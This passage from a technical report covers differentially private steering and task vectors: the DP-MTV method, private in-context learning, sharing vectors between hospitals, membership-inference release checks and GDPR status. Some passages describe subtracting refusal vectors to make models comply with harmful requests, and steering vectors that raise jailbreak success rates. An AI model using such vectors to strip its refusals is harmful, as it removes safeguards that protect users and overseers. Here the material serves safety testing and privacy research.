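Ngong and colleagues work with models that take both images and text. Such a model can learn a task from demonstrations in its prompt, which is called in-context learning, but a single image takes up hundreds of tokens, so only a few demonstrations fit. A multimodal task vector gets around this limit. It is an average of activations from many prompts, each with a few demonstrations, and the developer later puts it in place of the model's own activations. Their method, DP-MTV, makes the average private in four steps:

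1. Divide the private examples into 100 separate groups. For questions about images, each group has nine examples, eight of which serve as demonstrations for the ninth.
2. Run each group through the model as one prompt, record the activations of the attention heads (the parts of a layer that gather information from other tokens) at the last token, and clip them to length 1 at each of 32 layers.
3. Average over the groups and add Gaussian noise once.
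4. Choose which attention heads will receive the noisy average. At those heads, it replaces the model's own activations for every later question.

As with PSA, answering later questions causes no further privacy loss. But the protection depends on the number of groups (100) rather than the number of examples (900), because changing one demonstration can change the activations for its whole group. The noise therefore has to hide one group's contribution out of 100.

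Ngong and colleagues correctly use a factor of √32 to combine the layers and put the sensitivity at √32/100, or 0.057, which is the most one group can contribute. But replacing an example can reverse the group's contribution, which doubles the change to 0.113. With the noise they add for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the exact ε for replacing an example is about 2.2, as calculated for this report.

The heads can be chosen in two ways. The first uses public data, so it uses none of the privacy budget. The second trains a selection policy on the private examples, keeps the 12 sets of heads that the policy proposes most often, and picks one of them with added noise. The noise protects only the final pick. Changing one private example could alter which 12 sets are kept, and the stated ε doesn't cover that.

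The main success was on VizWiz, a collection of questions that blind people asked about their photographs. With Qwen-VL, accuracy was about 35% without demonstrations, 54.6% with an ordinary task vector, and 50.4% with the private one at ε = 1. Ngong and colleagues also tested ε at 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5, but plotted those results without giving exact values. On VizWiz, accuracy approached that of the ordinary vector at ε = 5. In image classification, the private vector matched or beat the ordinary one when ε was above 0.5. The version that uses private data to select heads usually needed ε of at least 1 for stable results.

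These results would be of limited use to a hospital. The ordinary task vector improved Qwen-VL by only 1.7 points on radiology questions, so the private version had little improvement to preserve. Another model, Idefics2, scored higher on VizWiz with the private vector than with the ordinary one (59.0% against 56.5%), but the method failed on both sets of medical questions.

As with PrivSV, the noise looks too large for the reported accuracy. At ε = 1, its standard deviation is 0.21 per entry. For a layer with 4,096 entries, the noise vector has a length of about 13.5, while the clipped average has a length of at most 1. The selected heads therefore receive mostly noise. The signal might still have an effect because it points the same way for every question and extends over many layers.

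However, reducing the noise barely changed accuracy. Increasing the number of groups from 50 to 1,000 makes the noise 20 times smaller, but accuracy on VizWiz went from 49.8% to 48.7%. (The version with private head selection scored 42% to 47% in the same test, apart from an implausible 77.2% at 100 groups.) If the improvement came mainly from the private average, less noise should have raised accuracy. Much of the improvement may instead come from selecting the right heads and suppressing their usual output.

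The classification results show the same pattern. In choosing between two flower species, the private vector reached 96.2% accuracy and the ordinary one 76.8%. Ngong and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to a weak baseline, and suggest that clipping and noise may also reduce extreme activations. A researcher could test these explanations by selecting heads in the same way with pure noise in place of the average, and again with zeros.

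### Compared with protecting the prompt

An owner can also leave the private examples in the prompt and protect the text that the model generates. *Differentially Private In-context Learning via Sampling Few-shot Mixed with Zero-shot Outputs* (Flemings, Gan and colleagues, 2025) does this one token at a time. For each token, the method draws four private demonstrations at random and runs the model five times, once with each demonstration and once with none. It then pulls each of the four predictions towards the prediction made without a demonstration until the gap is below a set limit, multiplies the four adjusted predictions and samples the next token from the product. The method adds no noise because the sampling supplies the randomness.

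Every token of every answer adds to the privacy loss. The provider has to set a maximum number of questions in advance and replace the private dataset when it runs out. For summaries of chat conversations by the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with a budget for 100 questions, the scores on a measure of word overlap were:

| No private examples | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | No privacy protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
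| 21.8 | 28.7 | 30.1 | 30.4 | 30.4 |

In a test with Llama 3 at ε = 4, extending the budget from 100 to 10,000 questions lowered performance by only about one point. By that measure, accumulation is less damaging than one might expect, at least for short summaries.

*Public Data Assisted Differentially Private In-Context Learning* (Joo, Koh and Jung, 2025) protects whole answers instead of tokens. For every question, the model writes 100 answers from different groups of private examples and more from public ones. An algorithm adds noise as it groups similar answers, and the model chooses from public answers that represent the largest groups. Each question adds to the privacy loss. The private records added little on questions that patients had put to doctors. The word-overlap score was 22.2 at ε = 1, 23.4 at ε = 3 and 23.7 at ε = 8, compared with 21.6 for four public examples from another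 medical website and no private data.

| Method | When it uses private examples | Model runs | Effect of further answers on privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy vector | once, before deployment | one per token | none |
| Flemings and colleagues, live | at every token | five per token | uses up the budget |
| Joo and colleagues | for every answer | more than 100 answers for each one returned | uses up the budget |

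Flemings and colleagues also offer a version that avoids the accumulating privacy loss. The provider uses the private examples once, to generate protected answers to a few public questions, then includes those questions and answers in every prompt. On chat summaries at ε = 2, this version scored 27.1, three points below the live version. On a text simplification task, it scored higher than using the private examples without protection.

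Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared noisy vectors with token-by-token methods for generating synthetic text. At ε = 5, their vectors scored 72.3 for similarity to real film reviews, and the best token-by-token method scored 14.9. At ε = 3, that method used up its privacy budget before producing any usable text. But on reviews of shops and restaurants, where the private set had 560,000 examples instead of 25,000, the token-by-token method scored 69.8 at ε = 5 and the vectors scored 62.9. Token-by-token methods benefit from a large set because they combine predictions from many private examples. Vectors do better when the set is small or the texts are long.

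The guarantees also protect against different attackers. Flemings and colleagues' method protects against someone who sees only the generated tokens, so the provider must keep the demonstrations and the full token probabilities secret. The guarantee for a properly calibrated noisy vector covers the vector itself, so the hospital can give it to another company without sharing any records.

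## Sharing steering vectors between organisations

Organisations already exchange steering vectors, mostly ones made from public or invented prompts. Popular software for running language models can load another person's vector from a file, so there are few technical obstacles to sharing a vector derived from private examples.

### How vectors circulate today

Many people use llama.cpp to run open models on their own computers. Its manual page on Debian's website calls steering vectors "control vectors" and lists options for loading one or more vector files, scaling each of them and choosing the range of layers they affect. llama.cpp's *cvector-generator* shows users how to make their own vectors. An update listed in NewReleases' *github ggml-org/llama.cpp b8416* added support for control vectors to the model types that still lacked it.

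Companies that serve many users at once often run vLLM, an open-source program built for speed. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) adds steering to vLLM and supplies ready-made vectors for eight areas, including safety, personality and writing style. In the paper's test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with three vectors applied at every layer, the model produced large batches of long answers at about 91% of its normal speed. *vLLM Hook v0* (Ko and Chen, 2026) describes a similar plug-in from IBM Research.

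*vLLM-lens*, a plug-in on PyPI from a UK government software account, lets a user send a steering vector with each request. This is convenient for research, but sending a private vector to another company's server shares it with that company.

Some projects publish their steering vectors. A repository on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, offers vectors for creative writing and lists the prompts used to derive them, such as "You are an author." The project page for safety-research's *assistant axis* links to vectors that steer three open models towards or away from their usual assistant persona. *Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face* offers contrastive pairs for behaviours such as conciseness, rather than vectors, so that recipients can derive a vector for whichever model they use.

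*Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) describes the exchange of steering vectors as small compared with the sharing of whole models, though it already includes hobbyists, researchers and a commercial service. Publishing a line like "You are an author" harms nobody, but the risk grows when owners treat confidential examples the same way.

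### Why owners turn to internal data

Sometimes an owner has to derive a vector from private data. For example, no public dataset records how one hospital's doctors choose between treatments. Owners may also expect a model to respond best to vectors made from its own fine-tuning data, which companies often keep confidential. Bodin and colleagues tested this idea in October 2026 under the name genesis steering.

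The researchers used Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, both built on Llama 3.1 8B. Tülu's fine-tuning data are public. The developers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct have not disclosed theirs, and none of the test datasets is known to be among them. The researchers derived one refusal vector from each of seven safety datasets, three of which are in Tülu's fine-tuning data. They subtracted each vector to make the models comply with harmful requests and added it to make them refuse harmless ones. The score is the share of prompts on which at least one of the tested steering strengths changed the model's behaviour, averaged over subtraction and addition.

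| Dataset | In Tülu's fine-tuning data? | Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| WildJailbreak | yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| CoCoNot | yes | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| CoCoNot, rows left out of the mixture | no | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| HH-RLHF | no | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | no | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| Do-Not-Answer | no | 0.730 | 0.667 |

On average, Tülu's own three datasets did better than the external ones. The gap was about 0.07 on Tülu and 0.09 on Llama, which as far as anyone knows was never trained on any of them. If familiarity with the data were the reason, the gap should have been larger on Tülu. Tülu's datasets may just contain better examples of refusal.

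One weak dataset, Do-Not-Answer, also accounts for much of the gap. Without it, the gap shrinks to 0.01 on Tülu and 0.04 on Llama, calculated for this report from the scores above. HH-RLHF, an external dataset, beat two of Tülu's own three datasets on both models. The cleanest comparison is between the two parts of CoCoNot, because they come from the same source. The rows left out of Tülu's training did as well as the rows used in it.

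Bodin and colleagues also used membership inference to look for likely fine-tuning examples. On Tülu, vectors from the top-ranked examples scored 0.974 to 0.979, compared with an average of 0.966 for vectors from random selections. On Llama, vectors from the top-ranked examples scored 0.489 to 0.885, compared with an average of 0.943 for random selections. An owner who does not know what a model was trained on could therefore get worse results by choosing examples with membership inference than by choosing them at random.

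For a general behaviour such as refusal, these results are a reason to try public data first. They are weak evidence about a hospital's preferences, because the study covers only refusal, at one layer of two closely related models. The hospital could derive a second vector from published case reports and test both on the same questions. If the public vector gives most of the private vector's improvement, sharing the private one may not be worth the risk.

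### What each way of sharing reveals and costs

If the private examples do add something, the owner has several ways to pass on the benefit.

| What the owner shares | What others may learn about the examples | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vector and examples | everything | unsuitable for confidential examples |
| Vector alone | the general subject, and whether some records were used | recipients cannot recompute it |
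| Vector with noise | the general subject, but little about any one record | weaker steering, especially with few examples |
| Vector rebuilt from synthetic examples | whatever the synthetic text retains from the real text | may lose what made the private examples useful |
| Only the text of a steered model | the same kinds of facts as from the vector, but with more effort | the owner has to run the model |
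| Joint vector with noise | the general subject of the pooled examples, but little about any one record | several owners have to agree on one procedure |

Synthetic examples are safest when their writer sees only a general description of the task. If a language model instead rewrites each patient's record, the new version can still contain a rare combination of age, illness and treatment.

A service that returns only text has the advantage that the owner can limit the number of queries and shut the service down, whereas nobody can recall a published file. Text can still leak, as the canary experiment suggests, so the owner may want to add noise to the vector here too. The service must not return activations, which vLLM-lens can do on request. For an open model, a user could compute the unsteered activation h at the first steered layer and subtract it from the steered one:

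(h + λv) − h = λv

This gives the user the vector, up to its strength and rounding, so the service would protect it no better than publication.

### Computing a joint vector

Several owners, such as hospitals, can pool their examples without showing them to one another. In a simple version of secure aggregation, each hospital adds up its own clipped difference vectors. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random vector, which one adds to its total and the other subtracts. When a coordinator adds up what the hospitals send, the random vectors cancel, so the coordinator learns only the overall total.

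This is safer than sending activations to the coordinator. Cha, Chen and Vikalo (2025), in *FedProTIP*, warn that attackers could reconstruct private data from shared activations, and mention an earlier system that combined compressed activations through secure aggregation. Nobody appears to have published a steering vector made this way.

Secure aggregation hides each hospital's contribution but doesn't protect the finished vector, which has the same weaknesses as any other average. If only two hospitals take part, each can subtract its own total from the combined total and learn the other's exactly. The hospitals therefore need to add noise before they send anything.

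How much noise each hospital adds depends on whether it trusts the others. Suppose five hospitals contribute equally and the final average needs noise with standard deviation σ. If each supplies a fifth of the variance, the noise in the result is σ. But four hospitals that worked together could subtract their own noise along with their own data, leaving only σ/√5 to protect the fifth hospital. To be protected even if the other four collude, each hospital has to supply the full σ, which raises the noise in the result to √5 × σ.

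### A hospital with 300 pairs

Suppose the hospital has 300 pairs, each from a different patient, and wants to give a partner clinic a vector for five layers of Llama 2. It has already found that a vector derived from published cases works noticeably worse.

Sharing the plain average would be hard to justify. An attacker using the membership test described earlier could have error rates anywhere from about 3% to 34%, depending on how many directions the test can use, which is unknown. An attacker who knew 299 of the 300 records could recover the remaining record's difference vector almost exactly.

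The hospital therefore adds noise and aims for a noise ratio of 0.5. At that ratio, even that attacker has error rates of at least 40% when the two rates are equal. The ratio corresponds to an ε of about 2.0 at δ = 0.00001. The table gives the noise needed if the hospital scales each difference vector to a length of at most 1, as Goel and colleagues do. The figures were calculated for this report.

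| Arrangement | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|
| The hospital alone, five layers | 0.030 |
| The hospital alone, one layer | 0.013 |
| Five such hospitals, five layers, trusting one another | 0.006 |
| Five such hospitals, five layers, safe against the other four | 0.013 |

In the closest published evidence, Goel and colleagues' corrigibility vector, derived from 290 pairs, still worked with noise of 0.04. But the model already partly showed that behaviour, and treatment choices may depend on finer distinctions that noise would obscure. The hospital can test the noisy vector on public cases to see whether it still works.

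If the noise does too much damage, the simplest remedy is to steer at one layer, provided that is enough to change the model's answers. Averaging vectors with four similar hospitals would help as much or more, but all five would have to use the same model, layers, question template and clip length. Their doctors would also have to agree broadly on treatment, or the average would not represent any hospital's practice.

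The number of patients matters more than any of these choices. If the 300 pairs came from only 60 patients, with five pairs each, the hospital alone would need noise of 0.15 at five layers, which would probably ruin the vector.

None of these arrangements hides the subject of the records. If the pairs came from an HIV clinic and the hospital did not want that known, it could run the steered model itself and let the partner send questions, although the answers might still suggest the subject. It could also have a single partner sign a contract that forbids passing the vector on, but it would have no such control over a vector in a public repository.

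### What a recipient can verify

A recipient who has the examples, the model and the settings can recompute a vector that is a plain average and check that it matches the file. A match shows that the owner described the vector's origin correctly. The partner clinic can't run this check, because the hospital must not hand over its records.

Noise makes the vector harder to verify. Even someone who had the records could not reproduce the vector without knowing the exact noise, and anyone who knows the noise can subtract it. The hospital could let an independent auditor repeat the calculation on its premises and confirm that the number of pairs, the clipping and the noise are as stated.

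The organisation sharing the vector could also publish a hash, a short code calculated from the example file, to show later that the file had not changed. The hash should cover the whole file together with a long random number that stays secret. Publishing a separate hash for each record would let anyone with a patient's exact record determine whether it was in the set.

An owner who publishes a plain vector has a reason to withhold the question template, since an attacker needs it to run a membership test. With properly calibrated noise, the privacy guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the template, so the hospital can document its method in detail. Banayeeanzade and colleagues generate synthetic text with a differential privacy guarantee, which also covers a vector derived from that text. The owner can then publish the synthetic examples along with the vector, so anyone can recompute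 it. However, the synthetic text may not preserve the doctors' preferences well enough for steering.

Aidakhmetov and colleagues show that a vector can have harmful effects even when its examples look harmless, so recomputing the vector doesn't establish that it is safe to use. They conclude that recipients must test shared vectors on adversarial inputs as well as on the ordinary requests they are advertised for.

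Vectors made in good faith need the same tests. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using vectors for traits such as openness and sycophancy. They sent the models harmful requests, both plainly and with simple jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals. Depending on the trait, steering raised the share of successful attacks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. With plain requests, the changes were usually below 15 points.

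A trait's name was a poor guide to how its vector affected safety. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made the models less safe, as one might guess, but a vector for coordinating with other AIs made them safer. The angle between the vector and the model's refusal direction was a better predictor. The refusal direction is the difference between the model's average activations for harmful and harmless requests. For one type of jailbreak, this angle explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in every model except the smallest. Removing the part of a vector that lay along the refusal direction reduced the vector's effect on safety.

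The partner clinic can make these measurements without seeing any records. It should compare the model with and without the vector, at the strengths it plans to use, on harmful requests with and without jailbreaks, harmless requests that the model ought to answer, and medical questions with known answers. The clinic has to test the exact file the hospital sent, because each draw of noise points in a different direction and could have different side effects.

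### A check before release

The hospital can run tests that the clinic can't, because it knows which records it used. *FPLIER* (Malpetti, Berchtold and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure of this kind for genetics, in which several institutions use secure aggregation to build a joint model of gene-expression data without pooling their samples. These data record how active each gene is in a tissue sample.

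In the experiments, each institution held back 10% of its samples. Once the joint model was finished, each could test whether the model represented the samples used in training better than those held back. Under the protocol, an institution that finds the difference too large can ask the consortium to block the release. The members can then change the training set or decide not to publish.

In the tests, aggregation alone did not hide which samples had been used. When the consortium had fewer samples than genes, a coordinator who saw only the combined statistics could identify the included samples almost perfectly. Attacks on the finished model were weaker but still did well above chance. Adding public samples or using fewer genes reduced the coordinator's accuracy to near chance once samples outnumbered genes. But for two institutions in one simulated consortium, adding more public data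 hardly changed the success of the attack on the finished model, and an average over all institutions would have concealed their risk. The study did not use differential privacy.

The threshold of one sample per gene does not apply to steering vectors, because the coordinator in that system sees a large table of how genes vary together, while a steering vector is only an average. Public examples also help less. If the hospital added 1,200 public pairs to its 300, a recipient who knew the public pairs could subtract their contribution. Malpetti and colleagues describe the same weakness and reduce it by keeping secret which public samples each institution used. If the hospital added noise to the average, the public pairs would reduce the noise required to a fifth, but would also reduce the private pairs' contribution to a fifth.

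The basic procedure still works for vectors. The hospital sets some records aside before it starts, derives the vector from the rest, and runs the membership test on both groups. The held-back records must resemble the others in every way except membership, or other differences can inflate the result. Bodin and colleagues' membership scores separated Tülu's refusal training data from other datasets with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.97, where AUC is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Within WildGuardMix, where members and non-members had the same source and style, the AUC was 0.52 to 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so most of the apparent success came from differences between the datasets.

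Holding back 10% of 300 pairs leaves 30 non-members, which limits what the test can show. If the test had no power at all, chance alone could still move the AUC anywhere between about 0.39 and 0.61. That is precise enough to detect serious leakage, since a plain average of the other 270 pairs would give about 0.73 if the test could use 200 directions. It's far too imprecise to rule out rare but confident identifications. Even if the test falsely flagged none of the 30, the true false positive rate could be as high as 9.5%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 non-members, as many as the hospital has pairs. (These are calculations for this report, at 95% confidence.)

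The hospital can partly make up for this by examining individual scores, starting with patients who have rare conditions. It can also check its code separately by planting a different canary in each of two otherwise identical sets and drawing fresh noise many times. The final test should use the file the partner will receive, after any rounding or format conversion, and cover all its layers together.

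If that file fails, the hospital should look for the cause. Drawing new noise until a vector passes would make the released noise depend on the private records, and the stated ε does not cover that dependence. A pass is reassuring only about the attacks the hospital tried, so testing can't replace the noise.

The hospital also needs a record of every version it has released. Suppose it publishes a plain average v₁ of 300 pairs, and one patient then withdraws consent. The hospital removes that patient's pair and publishes a new average, v₂. Anyone with both files can calculate

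300v₁ − 299v₂

which is the withdrawn patient's difference vector, almost exact if the files keep enough digits. The correction would expose the one person who had asked to be left out. With separate noise of 0.03 in each version, the result would have noise of about 13 in every entry, which would completely hide a difference vector of length 1 or less.

For each version, the log should list the records used, the model, layers, template, clip length, noise level, recipients and test results. The hospital can use it to add up the privacy loss across releases, including vectors derived from the same records for other models. The log should not contain the noise itself or the random seed that produced it.

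### When a vector may count as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identified or identifiable people. No official text appears to address steering vectors, so how the rules apply to them must be inferred from decisions about other kinds of data.

The closest guidance is Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024 by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities. The Board says that an AI model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment must cover all the means that the developer or anyone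 else is reasonably likely to use.

Both conditions have a counterpart for the hospital, since someone might extract information from the vector or obtain it by questioning the steered model. The opinion lists membership inference among the attacks that developers should test for, and treats differential privacy as relevant evidence. A low noise ratio, a documented release check and a record of each version would therefore support a claim that the vector is anonymous. A plain average of 300 pairs would be harder to defend as anonymous, particularly if membership alone would reveal a diagnosis.

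Whether a steering vector is personal data may differ between the hospital and its partner. *EDPS v SRB*, decided by the EU's Court of Justice in September 2025, concerned comments that shareholders and creditors of a failed bank had sent to the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency. The agency passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The Court held that such data are not necessarily personal data for every recipient, because it depends on whether the recipient could reasonably identify the people concerned. But it assessed the agency's duty to inform commenters about recipients of their data from the agency's own position when it collected the comments, and the agency could identify the commenters.

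By analogy, a vector might not be personal data for a partner clinic that has no realistic way to access the hospital's patient records. The hospital has those records, so it probably has to treat the vector more cautiously and tell its patients who receives it. Publishing the vector would weaken the argument for anonymity, because recipients could then include employers, insurers and relatives who already know part of a patient's history.

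In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would change the GDPR's definition of personal data so that it is applied separately to each holder of the information. Information would not become personal data for its holder merely because a later recipient could identify someone from it. In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged legislators to reject the new definition. The proposal has no legal force until the European Parliament and the Council adopt it, so an owner who wants to rely on the new definition would first need to check whether it has passed and in what form.

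The hospital needs a legal basis for running patients' records through the model, because that step processes health data even if the finished vector is anonymous. The laboratory's hazardous test prompts describe pathogens, not people, so data protection law does not keep their subject secret. The laboratory has to rely on contracts and on controlling who receives the vector.
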